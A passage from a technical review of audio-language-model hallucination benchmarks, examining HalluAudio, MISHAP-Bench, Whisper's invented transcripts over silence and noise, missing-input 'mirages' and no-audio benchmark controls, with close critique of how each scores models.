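One task in *HalluAudio* gives models clips without intelligible speech and the question "What does the speaker say in the recording?" The reference answer is "None". For one clip of white noise, Phi-4-Multimodal produced an invitation to subscribe for more videos, MiMo-Audio produced "Thank you for watching!", and GPT-4o-Audio produced the opening of a talk on tuition costs. These answers are stock phrases and plausible prose rather than mishearings of a particular word, as one would expect if the language prior had supplied them.

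Ten of the eleven models tested on this task were correct less than 9 per cent of the time, including GPT-4o-Audio at 6.04 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash at 2.14 per cent. The exception was Llama-Omni2, an open model for spoken conversation, which scored 99.93 per cent.

There is good reason to doubt that Llama-Omni2 detected what the other models missed. Its published reply to the white noise was "I'm sorry, I don't have access to the recording." Zhao and colleagues convert replies of this kind to "Refusal", but they do not state whether a refusal counts as correct when the reference answer is "None". If it does, a model that always denies having the recording would get nearly full marks. Some evidence suggests that refusals do not count as correct. Zhao and colleagues list Llama-Omni2's reply among the errors, along with Kimi-Audio's "I don't know". Gemini-2.5-Flash also gained nothing from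 refusals on this task, although it refused to answer on most of the other speech tasks, but it may have invented speech here instead of refusing, as it did for the white noise.

The score of 99.93 per cent is also odd for a task with 192 questions. Zhao and colleagues ran each model three times, which gives 576 answers, so a single wrong answer would lower the score to 99.83 per cent. A model with one mistake would need more than 1,300 answers to score 99.93, so the figure probably comes from a larger set of questions than the one they describe.

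As a control, an experimenter could ask Llama-Omni2 the same question about clips of clear speech and count how often it denies having a recording. Until someone reports that rate, the 99.93 per cent result is not evidence that the model can recognise an absence of speech.

The low scores reflect refusals as well as invented content, and possibly correct descriptions that the keywords missed. Pengi, an early audio language model from Microsoft, answered "static", a fair description of white noise, but Zhao and colleagues did not mark it as correct, and Pengi scored 0.00 on the task. The examples show that several models do invent speech, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's score of 2.14 per cent doesn't mean that it did so for the other 97.86 per cent of clips.

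### Bias, refusals and some strange scores in music

Zhao and colleagues also found a bias towards "yes", which was strongest for questions about order and counting. Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio showed it most. Two of the environmental sound tasks illustrate the bias: one asks about a sound on the clip's label, and the other asks about a randomly chosen label. Kimi-Audio was right on 93.6 per cent of the questions about labelled sounds and 6.4 per cent of those about random ones. Unless it refused some of the questions, it must have said "yes" to about 94 per cent of the sounds in both groups, which gives a sensitivity of zero. Qwen2.5-Omni was right on 88.0 and 98.2 per cent, so its bias on questions about order did not extend to questions about whether a sound was present.

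They call it a false refusal when a model refuses to answer a question that the recording does answer. Gemini-2.5-Flash refused across most tasks, sometimes saying that it had no access to audio files or asking the user to supply one. These refusals probably explain its very low scores. Asked whether two speakers' voices overlapped, it was right 9.84 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. Asked which of two spoken words was louder, it scored zero. Scores this far below chance are poor evidence of how well the model hears. It may have learned to say that it has no access to audio, or the recordings may sometimes have failed to reach it, and these explanations can't be told apart from accuracy alone.

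In *HalluAudio*, GPT-4o-Audio beats Gemini-2.5-Flash by a wide margin in all three domains, but *AudioTrust* (2025), a broader test of trustworthiness, places Gemini-2.5-Flash among the models that generally resist hallucination well and GPT-4o-Audio often among the weaker ones. The two benchmarks differ in their questions and in how they run and score the models. A model can easily move from the bottom to the top if it refuses half the questions on one test and few on another.

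The music results raise a more basic problem, because some of the scores are hard to believe as measures of what a model can hear. On three tasks (the order of two sounds, which of two sounds is louder, and whether a clip is speech or music), 21 of the 30 scores are exactly 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Kimi-Audio scored 100 per cent on both order and loudness but 0 on telling speech from music.

A model could get such scores by giving the same answer to every question. If the right answer to every question in a task is "yes", a model that always says "yes" scores 100 and a model that always says "no" scores 0. If half of the right answers are "yes", both score 50. The program that extracts answers could also produce a zero, for example if it searches for the word "first" and the model names the sound instead.

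Constant answers can't be the whole explanation, however. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-4o-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni both said "yes" to nearly all the questions about order in music, yet GPT-4o-Audio scored 99.66 per cent and Qwen2.5-Omni 49.38. Nearly identical answers to the same questions should get nearly identical scores, so either the models answered different questions or the scoring differed between them. The examples in *HalluAudio* and its larger contrasts in environmental sound are still informative, but its music averages are not a reliable basis for ranking models.

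### Questions with a trap in them

*MISHAP-Bench*, which Soi and colleagues released in September 2026, has 12,000 questions, all open-ended. Its 3,000 clips, 1,000 each of music, environmental sound and speech, come from six existing collections, and every clip has a description. The description is a human listener's caption for some collections, a transcript for speech, and the stroke and tonic pitch for recordings of the mridangam, a South Indian drum.

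Soi and colleagues gave each clip and its description to a multimodal model, which wrote two questions about the clip's contents (context questions) and two about related facts (knowledge questions). Each question contains a false assumption or asks for something that the model being tested has little basis to supply. The table lists the seven kinds of question, with the hallucination rates of three of the ten models tested.

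| Kind of question | Example | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 3.7 Flash | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Context* | | | | |
| Contradicted premise: changes something that is there | How many drum-kit hits are audible? (The percussive sounds come from a guitar.) | 49.3% | 55.9% | 85.0% |
| Absent premise: adds something that is not there | How many times does the cat meow? (There is only a doorbell.) | 49.6% | 34.8% | 90.9% |
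| False negation: denies something that is there | A question claims that the speaker never names William. (He does.) | 44.0% | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| *Knowledge* | | | | |
| Niche specifics: asks for an obscure detail | What was the exact date of the atomic strike after Hiroshima? | 26.9% | 22.5% | 56.2% |
| Unknowable provenance: asks what no recording could reveal | Who recorded this shattering glass, and with which microphone? | 1.4% | 34.2% | 49.3% |
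| False authority: cites an invented source | What does the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas" report? | 19.3% | 12.5% | 95.2% |
| False premise: states a false fact about the world | A question describes Alberta as a US state. | 54.6% | 25.8% | 82.8% |
| **All questions** | | **36.1%** | **36.5%** | **74.8%** |

The sorting into kinds is imperfect. The date of the Nagasaki bombing, for example, is well known, and a model that declined to give it would be unhelpful, though not hallucinating. The sorting is still useful because Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.7 Flash have almost the same overall rate but quite different weaknesses. Qwen2.5-Omni almost never invents the name of a recordist, but it accepts false facts about the world twice as often as Gemini does.

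### How the judge reaches a verdict

The judge is a text model, Qwen3.8-27B. It reads the question, the response, the clip's description and a short rubric that defines hallucinated and grounded responses to that question. For knowledge questions it can also run up to three web searches. It then checks each claim in the response and gives one verdict on the whole, so a single unsupported detail is enough for the response to count as hallucinated.

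The instructions for knowledge questions require the judge to mark a reply as a hallucination if it says that the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas" does not cover a particular stroke, because the book is invented and the reply implies that it exists. The judge must also mark any figure for the peak frequency of this particular recording as a hallucination, even with "approximately" in front of it. A guess about who made the recording is acceptable if the model labels it as a guess, as is a reply that goes off topic without asserting anything the judge could check.

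To test the judge, Soi and colleagues had seven graduate researchers label 1,000 responses. The judge agreed with them on 90.1 per cent, about 4 percentage points below the researchers' agreement with one another. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.80. This agreement is respectable for a task that involves checking every claim in a paragraph, but it is probably somewhat inflated. Soi and colleagues revised the rubrics and instructions by studying disagreements on these same responses, and they do not mention holding out a separate set for the final test. The researchers could also see the rubric while labelling, so their verdicts were not fully independent of it.

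A judge that differs from people on one response in ten can't reliably separate scores of 36.1 and 36.5 per cent. Its errors could explain the gap between either score and 74.8 per cent only if they fell very heavily on one model.

### Music, speech and the value of saying nothing

All ten models hallucinated most on music and least on speech. Gemini 3.7 Flash had an overall hallucination rate of 54.4 per cent on music, 40.4 on environmental sound and 14.7 on speech. For context questions alone, the gap was wider, at 73.6 per cent on music and 9.5 on speech. Every model hallucinated in more than half of its answers to context questions on music and environmental sound.

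Soi and colleagues suggest that speech gives the model explicit words to check a premise against. If a question claims that the speaker never mentions William, the model only has to find "William" in what it heard. To reject a question about drum-kit hits, it has to recognise that a percussive sound came from the body of a guitar. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the results for knowledge questions, which require facts that the spoken words don't supply, such as which country Alberta is in. The advantage of speech mostly disappears on these questions, and nine of the ten models did worse on speech than on environmental sound.

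The descriptions may also account for some of the excess in music. A transcript records nearly all the words in a clip, but the name of a drum stroke captures very little of a piece of music, so the judge can confirm a true remark about speech more easily than one about a drum's tone or tempo. This alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 73.6 and 9.5 per cent.

Part of the difference between models comes from how often they decline to answer. Qwen2.5-Omni abstained on roughly three-quarters of the knowledge questions in environmental sound and speech, where its hallucination rates were 15.2 and 18.1 per cent. In music, it abstained about as often as Gemini 3.7 Flash, but it accepted false premises more often and gave fewer answers of its own. A correct answer doesn't lower the hallucination rate any more than an abstention does, so a model that always abstained would have a rate close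 to zero.

This may help to explain why newer models are not reliably better. Qwen3-Omni hallucinated in 63.6 per cent of responses, compared with 36.1 per cent for its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Omni. It also answered unanswerable questions about a recording's origin 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent. A model trained to be more forthcoming could easily show this pattern without hearing any worse, although Qwen3-Omni's higher rate on context questions (68.2 against 48.2 per cent) suggests that its willingness to answer is not confined to questions about origin. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, from April 2026, hallucinated less than the earlier MiMo-Audio (47.5 against 74.8 per cent). The rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash, from August 2026, was 36.5 per cent. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* likewise describes Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni as highly vulnerable to misleading questions.

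### Whether a wrong answer is a hallucination

Soi and colleagues object to the scoring of the two earlier benchmarks, *AHa-Bench* and *HalluAudio*. They took 1,000 responses to each, spread about evenly over the same eight open models, and scored each set with the benchmark's own scorer, human annotators and their judge. On both sets, the original scorer reported far more hallucination than the annotators did, while their judge's results were close to the annotators'. They say this is because a scorer based on correctness counts a response as hallucinated when it admits uncertainty, corrects a misleading premise or gives a supported but incomplete answer.

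The table shows how the two methods treat invented answers to the question "Is there a doorbell in this clip?", where the clip contains only a doorbell.

| Answer | Scored for correctness | Scored for groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | Right | Grounded |
| "Yes, and then a man opens the door." | Right | Hallucinated |
| "I can't tell from this recording." | Wrong | Grounded |
| "No, that is a telephone." | Wrong | Hallucinated, on a strict reading |

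The methods give different results for the man at the door and for the admission of uncertainty. If hallucination means an unsupported claim, groundedness is the better measure in both cases. The model invented the man, whether or not the "yes" before that detail is correct, and an admission of uncertainty isn't a claim.

Still, some of the gap that Soi and colleagues found arises because they had to convert the earlier benchmarks' scores into hallucination rates. Zhao and colleagues mainly report accuracy and give false refusals as a separate figure, so counting a refusal as wrong would not mislead someone who reads their results as accuracy. However, they encourage the conversion by calling false refusals a form of hallucination and by discussing low accuracy throughout as hallucination. *HalluAudio* also does not always penalise answers that correct a false premise. For the question "What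 does the female say in the recording?", about a clip with no female speaker, the reference answer is that no female is speaking, and Kimi-Audio scored 82.57 per cent on that task.

The telephone in the last row of the table is harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues found that several of the models in this comparison, including MiMo-Audio and Step-Audio 2 mini, almost never refused to answer questions about speech, so their wrong answers can't be explained as admissions of uncertainty. If human annotators still found much less hallucination than the original scorer did, they may have treated some plain errors as mishearing rather than invention. Soi and colleagues' stated aim of separating hallucination from a failure to understand the audio suggests this, but their definition, read strictly, would count the telephone as hallucination. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from cases like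 this, and a breakdown of the rescored responses by type of error would be more useful than the overall rates.

### The limits of the newer method

The judge in *MISHAP-Bench* reads descriptions and can't hear the clips, so it can mark a model wrong for reporting a real sound. The benchmark has some protection against this, since the model that wrote the questions had the audio as well as the description, and the human annotators could listen to the clips. Their 90 per cent agreement with the judge suggests that sounds missing from the descriptions don't change most verdicts. But that figure covers all question types together, and half of the benchmark is knowledge questions, which rarely depend on a faint background sound. Agreement on context questions about music would be the most useful figure, because the descriptions are least detailed there.

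Soi and colleagues also designed every question to lead the model astray. People do sometimes ask an assistant about a sound that isn't in a recording, but not every time, and they seldom cite an atlas that doesn't exist. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed to keep to the evidence in 36.5 per cent of its responses to these questions, but its rate of hallucination in ordinary use could be much lower and can't be calculated from the benchmark.

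*MISHAP-Bench* lacks ordinary questions, so a model that objected to every premise or declined to answer anything would do very well on it. This resembles the problem of models that always answer "no". Such a model would be a poor assistant, since it would also object to true premises. Soi and colleagues partly address this by reporting how often each model abstains on knowledge questions, but abstention is often the right response to their questions, so a high figure could reflect either good judgement or indiscriminate caution. Telling these apart would require matched questions with true premises, such as the same question about the cat for a clip that contains two meows. *HalluAudio* has an advantage here, despite the problems with its scores, because it includes many contrasting questions and measures refusals where an answer exists.

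A fair comparison of models would need at least the share of responses with unsupported claims, the share of answerable questions answered correctly, and the share of answerable questions refused. A single combined rate hides the difference between reporting a cat that isn't in the recording and declining to identify a doorbell that is. Groundedness scoring is the better measure of unsupported claims, but correctness is still the right measure of whether a model can recognize what is in the audio.

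Neither method tests whether an answer depends on the audio. A model can reject the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas" without hearing a note.

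## What models report when there is nothing to hear

When nobody speaks in a recording, any word in a model's transcript is invented. Scoring the transcript requires no reference caption and no judge to weigh individual claims. This makes empty input the cleanest test for hallucination, provided that the recording really contains no speech. A file of digital zeros certainly contains none, but a clip selected by its tags might contain some, because the tagger could have missed a voice in the background.

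Input can be empty in three ways. A silent recording has the usual length and format but almost no sound. A recording of noise, such as an engine or a waterfall, has sound but no words, though a model might mistake part of it for speech. Or there may be no file at all, only a written question about one. The model should then say that no recording arrived.

### Speech recognition on files without speech

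The oldest evidence concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. Whisper only transcribes and doesn't accept written questions, but like most audio language models, it has an audio encoder and a decoder that generates text one token at a time.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files without speech. It wrote text for 121,378 of them, or 40.3 per cent, not counting outputs that contained only punctuation or symbols. About 84 per cent of the files came from AudioSet, a large collection of tagged clips. The researchers removed files whose tags suggested speech, singing or other human voices, and left out music because the tags did not reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs.

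Silence and artificial noise made up only 3 per cent of those files, so the figure mostly reflects everyday sounds. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested large-v3 separately on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of a quiet room. The model wrote words for 26 clips and other output, such as a full stop, for the remaining 16.

To filter out text from segments without speech, Whisper assigns a probability to a special no-speech token during decoding. By default, the software discards a segment's text if this probability exceeds 0.6. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) measured how much text remains after this filter. They point out that the same decoder produces both the text and the score used to reject it, so the filter is not an independent check.

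The table shows how often large-v3 wrote text in the three studies.

| Study | Type of audio | Clips | Share with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Mostly everyday sounds, no music | 301,317 | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | Room tone | 42 | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | Music | 600 | 97.0% |
| Zolkepli | Other non-speech sounds (FSD50K) | 1,168 | 89.9% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 800 | 44.25% |
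| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 8,732 | 76.08% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Other non-speech sounds (FSD50K) | 8,621 | 21.35% |

Measured rates of invented speech range from 21 to 97 per cent for the same Whisper model, so no single number describes how often it happens. The type of sound accounts for some of the spread, and the software settings probably account for more. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program that companies use to run models, does not offer the no-speech threshold. Zolkepli's own tests probably ran without it too, since every clip produced some output. This could explain much of the gap between the two figures for FSD50K, a collection of labelled sounds. The lower figure also needs caution, because Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report the same 21.35 per cent for Whisper's small model, which may be a copying error.

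A recogniser that never wrote anything would score perfectly on all of these tests, so a low hallucination rate means little unless the model still recognises real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that retraining cut non-speech hallucination by over 80 per cent and that recognition of real speech held up. Across the five versions of Whisper that Zolkepli compared, however, those that wrote less over non-speech audio also tended to recover fewer spoken phrases.

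### Clip length and stock phrases

Barański and colleagues also tested the effect of clip length by cutting or joining 200 non-speech files to fixed lengths. Whisper produced text for 52.1 per cent of the clips at one second, 11.6 per cent at ten seconds, 27.4 per cent at 20 and 62.3 per cent at 30. At each length, fewer than a third of the hallucinations matched Whisper's output for the original file, so the kind of sound alone does not determine the words.

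The effect of length is less certain than these figures suggest. In a separate run on 8,272 ten-second AudioSet clips, Whisper wrote text for 31 to 49 per cent, depending on the category of sound, which is roughly three to four times the rate for the ten-second versions in the first experiment. Cutting and joining files changes more than their length, for example by introducing abrupt edges, and the 200 files may have been unusual in other ways.

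What Whisper writes is often the same few phrases. "Thank you" made up 24.8 per cent of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another 10.3 per cent, and the ten most common outputs accounted for half. At the other extreme, about a third of the hallucinations were texts that appeared only once in the whole experiment. (The list also includes "meow", at 0.48 per cent. If some of those clips contained a cat, Whisper's answer was a fair description of the sound, so even this test has a few debatable cases.)

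A rarer phrase, "subtitles by the amara org community", made up 0.46 per cent. It is an on-screen credit that hardly anyone says aloud, so Whisper is unlikely to have learned it from accurate transcripts of speech. Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases to training on video transcriptions. Zolkepli lists similar phrases in other languages, such as the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching".

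Audio models probably learn to output phrases like "Thanks for watching" from subtitle files in their training data. Subtitles at the end of a video may show a credit or a word of thanks over music or silence. If the training data includes such a stretch, the model learns to predict that text from audio without speech. When it later receives another recording without speech, the same words are a good prediction of what a subtitle file would contain, but they are a false transcript. Ahmed and colleagues' argument about images similarly suggests that a model without useful evidence gives the answer that usually goes with such a prompt.

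Zolkepli adds that the decoder has no token for silence. It can produce an empty transcript only by ending the text immediately, and training data that is mostly speech contains few examples of this.

### Invented sentences in recorded interviews

In real recordings, which mix speech with pauses, invented text appears next to accurate text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 13,140 segments from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews. Some speakers have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others are controls. The segments were about a sentence long and averaged ten seconds.

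In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues sent every segment to OpenAI's Whisper service twice. They expected words actually spoken to stay the same between runs and invented words to change. A program picked out segments where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and Whisper had written more than the human transcriber, and the researchers then checked these by hand. For example, one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

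Koenecke and colleagues confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4 per cent. Some segments produced them in both runs, so 312 transcripts contained invented text, about 1.2 per cent of all transcripts. They classified 38 per cent of the 312 as harmful. Violence, sexual content or demographic stereotypes appeared in 19 per cent, invented names, relationships or health conditions appeared in 13 per cent, and false signs of authority, such as thanks to viewers or a web address, appeared in 8 per cent. In one case the speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added that he had killed a number of people.

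The 1.4 per cent figure is probably an undercount, as Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge, because their method misses any invented text that was identical in both runs. Stock phrases seem the most likely to repeat, so the study may have missed more cases of "thank you for watching" than of unusual inventions like the one about egg wash.

### Pauses and speakers with aphasia

Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of those from the control group. The gap remained when Koenecke and colleagues matched the groups on age, education and other characteristics. They suggest that pauses cause the gap, since a voice detector found no speech in 41 per cent of the average aphasia recording, compared with 15 per cent for the control group.

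Within each group, though, segments with hallucinations had only slightly more non-vocal time than those without. The averages were 42.4 and 40.6 per cent in the aphasia group, and 16.2 and 15.4 per cent in the control group. In a regression that also allowed for the number of words and the speaker's background, an increase in non-vocal time from the control group's average to the aphasia group's was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of a hallucination (calculated from the published coefficient). Pauses therefore seem to contribute, but they may not explain the whole gap between the groups.

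Barański and colleagues provide more direct evidence that time without speech can cause hallucinations. They added non-speech sound before the speech, after it or on both sides in 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected hallucinations in 11.9 per cent of the files with 10-second additions and in 44.5 per cent with 30-second additions. They counted only repeated fragments and phrases from a list of known hallucinations, so they would have missed other invented text.

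Hallucinations were nearly as common with added silence as with added sound, at 17.1 and 21.1 per cent respectively across all the lengths tested. Phrases from the list appeared in 67.5 per cent of the hallucinations with silence but only 21.6 per cent of those with sound, where repetition was much more common. This fits the idea that Whisper defaults to stock phrases when the audio provides little to condition on.

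### Later measurements and use in hospitals and courts

The rate of about 1 per cent comes from tests in spring 2023. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments that had produced hallucinations, and only 12 (6 per cent) did so again. The drop points to a real improvement, because it is much larger than the normal variation between runs. By their published counts, a segment that failed in one of the spring runs failed in the other about 80 per cent of the time. They attribute the improvement to an update in late November.

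The researchers also found no comparable hallucinations on these segments from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or RevAI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favours the other services because the segments were chosen for Whisper's failures on them. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which describes a modified Whisper, reports that the model produced no harmful hallucinations on the recordings identified in the study but produced repetitive loops on ten of them.

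Newer figures for large-v3 vary widely with the source of the recordings. Zolkepli ran it on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and counted two clear signs of failure: a token sequence that repeated at least six times, and words where a voice detector found no speech. The rate was 54.7 per cent for AudioSet, 2.94 per cent for recorded meetings, 0.39 per cent for corporate conference calls and 0.05 per cent for parliamentary speeches. It was only 0.41 per cent for a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos, which Zolkepli attributes to its creators having cut the clips to the parts with speech. Researchers who test only on such collections would conclude that the problem is rare. These figures can't be compared directly with the 1.4 per cent, because Zolkepli's signs would miss most sentences that Whisper appends to real speech.

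Koenecke and colleagues warn that invented text could enter court records, transcripts of prison calls and patient notes, but they do not document cases. A later summary by Koenecke (2025), also titled *Careless Whisper*, links to an Associated Press report with a headline about an AI transcription tool used in hospitals that researchers say "invents things no one ever said". Measuring how often such errors enter patient records would require comparing the records with the original audio, because an invented sentence about a symptom can look just like a real one.

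### What general audio models say about silence

Whisper has to transcribe whatever it receives, whereas an audio language model can report that nobody is speaking. *MECAT* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of about 20,000 clips for testing detailed audio description, includes a small demonstration of what 17 models wrote about the speech in two clips labelled as silence. The table groups the models by their answers.

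| Answer | Models |
|---|---|
| Described speech in both clips | EnClap, Baichuan-Audio, Baichuan-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Described speech in one clip | Phi-4-Multimodal, MiMo-Audio, Qwen3-Omni, Step-Audio 2 mini, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Described other sounds in both clips, but no speech | Pengi, Kimi-Audio |
| Said that both clips contained no speech | Qwen3-Omni-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

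Audio Flamingo 3 reported a voice saying "Thank you" in both clips, MiMo-Audio reported the same words in one, and both sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni reported a voice saying "you". "Thank you" and "you" are among Whisper's six most common outputs for non-speech audio. These models may have learned them from transcripts that Whisper produced or from subtitles in their own training data, but which of these happened can't be determined from these examples.

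These two clips are illustrations and cannot establish a rate for any model. The standard prompt also included a request for "a caption describing the speech content in this audio", which implies that the audio contains speech. A model that invents a speaker may be following the wording of the request, and might do better if asked whether anyone is speaking. Zhao and colleagues created a similar difficulty by asking what the speaker says in clips with no intelligible speech.

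The silence label is less certain than it would be for a file of zeros. An automatic classifier assigned the clips to the silence category, and the human audit of *MECAT* covered only the other seven categories. Several models mentioned a rumble, a machine or a low tone, so the clips may contain some faint sound. But the models' descriptions of speech contradicted one another, so some of them must be wrong even if the clips aren't silent. For the second clip, Gemini 3 Flash described a man counting in Spanish before a guitar began, while Gemini 3 Pro described an urgent, hushed monologue.

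Larger tests of silence also need clips with real sound, to catch models that always report silence. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) measures invented sound in muted videos, so it also counts false claims of silence.

### Questions about a file that never arrived

When no audio file is attached, the model's answer can depend only on the text. The fullest evidence on this case comes from images. For *MIRAGE*, published in March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions that refer to a picture, such as a chest X-ray, a licence plate or a crowd, and sent them without any picture to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details over 60 per cent of the time. For the missing picture of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro reported a count of 98 people. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements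 on the visual evidence, most models described visual details for 90 to 100 per cent of the questions.

The measure may slightly overcount mirages. GPT-5 judged the responses, and any response that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. That would include a confident general answer that did not describe a picture.

Asadi and colleagues separate mirages from ordinary hallucinations because a mirage makes the premise of the whole conversation false, not just one detail. The model proceeds as if it had received a picture and bases everything that follows on it. In audio, reporting a cat in a clip that contains only a doorbell would be an ordinary hallucination, while describing a clip that failed to upload would be a mirage. Correcting one detail of the mirage would not help, because none of the description is based on a recording. The description could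 still happen to match the file the user meant to send.

Models accessed through consumer products acknowledged the missing image more often than the same developers' models did through the programming interface. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the consumer products have added safeguards. But when a prompt stated that it came with one attachment, the consumer products described missing images about as often as models did through the programming interface. Software that passes files between systems may add such a statement even when the attachment has failed to load.

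The image results do not establish a rate for audio models, which could behave differently. Khalooei and Sabokrou found that Qwen2-Audio still strongly favoured "yes" when they asked about a sound without supplying a recording. Some models make the opposite mistake. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-Omni2 a recording, it responded that it had no access to one. A fair test for audio would include questions with and without the file, and would count both invented recordings and false denials. In a voice assistant, the spoken question is itself audio, so the model would also have to distinguish the user's voice from the file the user is asking about.

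Accuracy without the evidence also depends on how the question is worded. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 questions about pictures that they did not provide. In one condition, they worded the questions as though the picture were present. In the other, they told the model that the picture was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower in most categories when the model was asked to guess. They infer that the model works differently in the two conditions and uses hidden patterns in the questions when it is not told that the picture is missing. However, they did not examine the model's internals, and the added instruction could have lowered accuracy in some other way. Either way, a test that asks a model to guess may underestimate how many questions it can answer without the evidence.

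## Benchmark scores when the audio is withheld or replaced

A high benchmark score is the usual evidence that an audio language model understands sound. Each question comes with a clip and a list of answers, often four, and the model picks an answer. If the model scores almost as well without the clip, most of its score came from the wording of the questions and from general knowledge.

An experimenter can take away the whole clip in four ways, which leave different things in place.

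| Control | What still reaches the model | What can distort the score |
|---|---|---|
| No audio | The question and the options | The model may refuse to answer, or may rarely have seen such a prompt in training |
| Silence | The question, the options and a stretch of empty audio | The empty audio can disturb the answer, and silence is real evidence for a question such as whether anyone speaks |
| Noise | The question, the options and a steady hiss | The model may take the hiss for rain or an engine |
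| Mismatched clip | The question, the options and a natural recording of something else | The other recording may support a wrong option or, by luck, the right one |

The meaning of a low score depends on the control. If a question about a doorbell clip is paired with a dog's bark instead, a model that listens will tend to choose the dog and be marked wrong, so mismatched clips can push its score below chance. With silence or no audio, a low score may mean that the model declined to answer. A refusal scores zero, while a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a cautious model will appear to depend on its audio more than a model that guesses.

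### Silence is not the same as no audio

Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave six audio language models text problems that need no recording, including school arithmetic and science questions. They then attached five seconds of silence, five seconds of quiet random noise or an everyday sound. If silence were neutral, it would leave the answers alone. To check, they counted the answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and called the result the influence rate:

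influence rate = (right to wrong + wrong to right) / all questions

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B got 79.15 per cent of the arithmetic right both without audio and with silence. Its influence rate, the share of answers that changed when silence was added, was 10.2 per cent, so about 5 per cent of its answers had become wrong and another 5 per cent had become right. Phi-4-Multimodal lost 2.6 points on the science questions, with an influence rate of 15.7 per cent.

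Both models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Small numerical differences between runs can still alter an answer, and Li, Lin and Lee do not report how often that happens when the same prompt is run twice. But when they replaced silence with noise, only 5.7 per cent of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's arithmetic answers changed between right and wrong. Numerical differences would affect that comparison too, so the larger share that changed when silence was added suggests that the presence of audio itself has an effect.

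Longer silences disrupted the model more, up to 30 seconds, the longest duration tested. This complicates the use of silence as a control, because silent clips normally match the length of the original and so disrupt the model more when the recording is long.

Average accuracy can remain stable under such disturbance because the changes largely cancel out. The result on a single question is much less reliable, since a model may answer correctly without audio and incorrectly with silence for reasons unrelated to the sound. A majority vote over eight sampled answers cut the influence rate on arithmetic to 4.3 per cent. An instruction to focus on the useful input made little difference.

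### How much accuracy survives without audio

Foo and colleagues tested eight models on three benchmarks without any audio. They used 1,000 questions from MMAU, which covers speech, sound and music; 1,000 from MMAR, which puts more weight on reasoning; and the multiple-choice part of *MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025), a set of 5,305 questions written by experts. They also gave the questions to each model's text backbone, the text-only language model its developers had built it from.

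The table shows the averages over the eight models. The last column is calculated from them.

| | With audio | No audio | Text backbone | Chance | Share of accuracy kept without audio | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 65.1% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 30.4% | 25.0% | 60.5% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 25.9% | 72.1% | 42% |

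The headline result is that models keep 60 to 72 per cent of their accuracy without any audio. This overstates the problem, because it credits the wording of the questions with points that anyone would get by guessing. A model that scores 50 per cent with the clips and guesses at random without them would keep half its accuracy, although it had found no shortcut at all. The last column subtracts chance from both scores before dividing:

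(accuracy without audio − chance) / (accuracy with audio − chance)

On MMAU, models keep 19.6 / 43.6, or 45 per cent, of their above-chance accuracy without the original audio. Correcting for chance changes which of the three benchmarks looks worst, from MMAU-Pro to MMAU. Across all three, models keep 29 to 45 per cent of their above-chance accuracy, which is still a large share.

The averages hide large differences between models. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored almost the same on MMAU with audio, at 75.0 and 74.8 per cent. Without audio, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9 per cent and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 48.7. Both have the same text backbone, which scored 45.5 per cent on its own. Most of the models did better without audio than their backbones did, and Foo and colleagues infer from this that audio training often strengthens the text prior. This may be because audio training sets contain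 questions in the same style as the benchmarks, which can teach a model what correct options tend to look like.

The next table shows the share of questions in each of Foo and colleagues' four categories. The shares are approximate averages, some calculated from the published figures.

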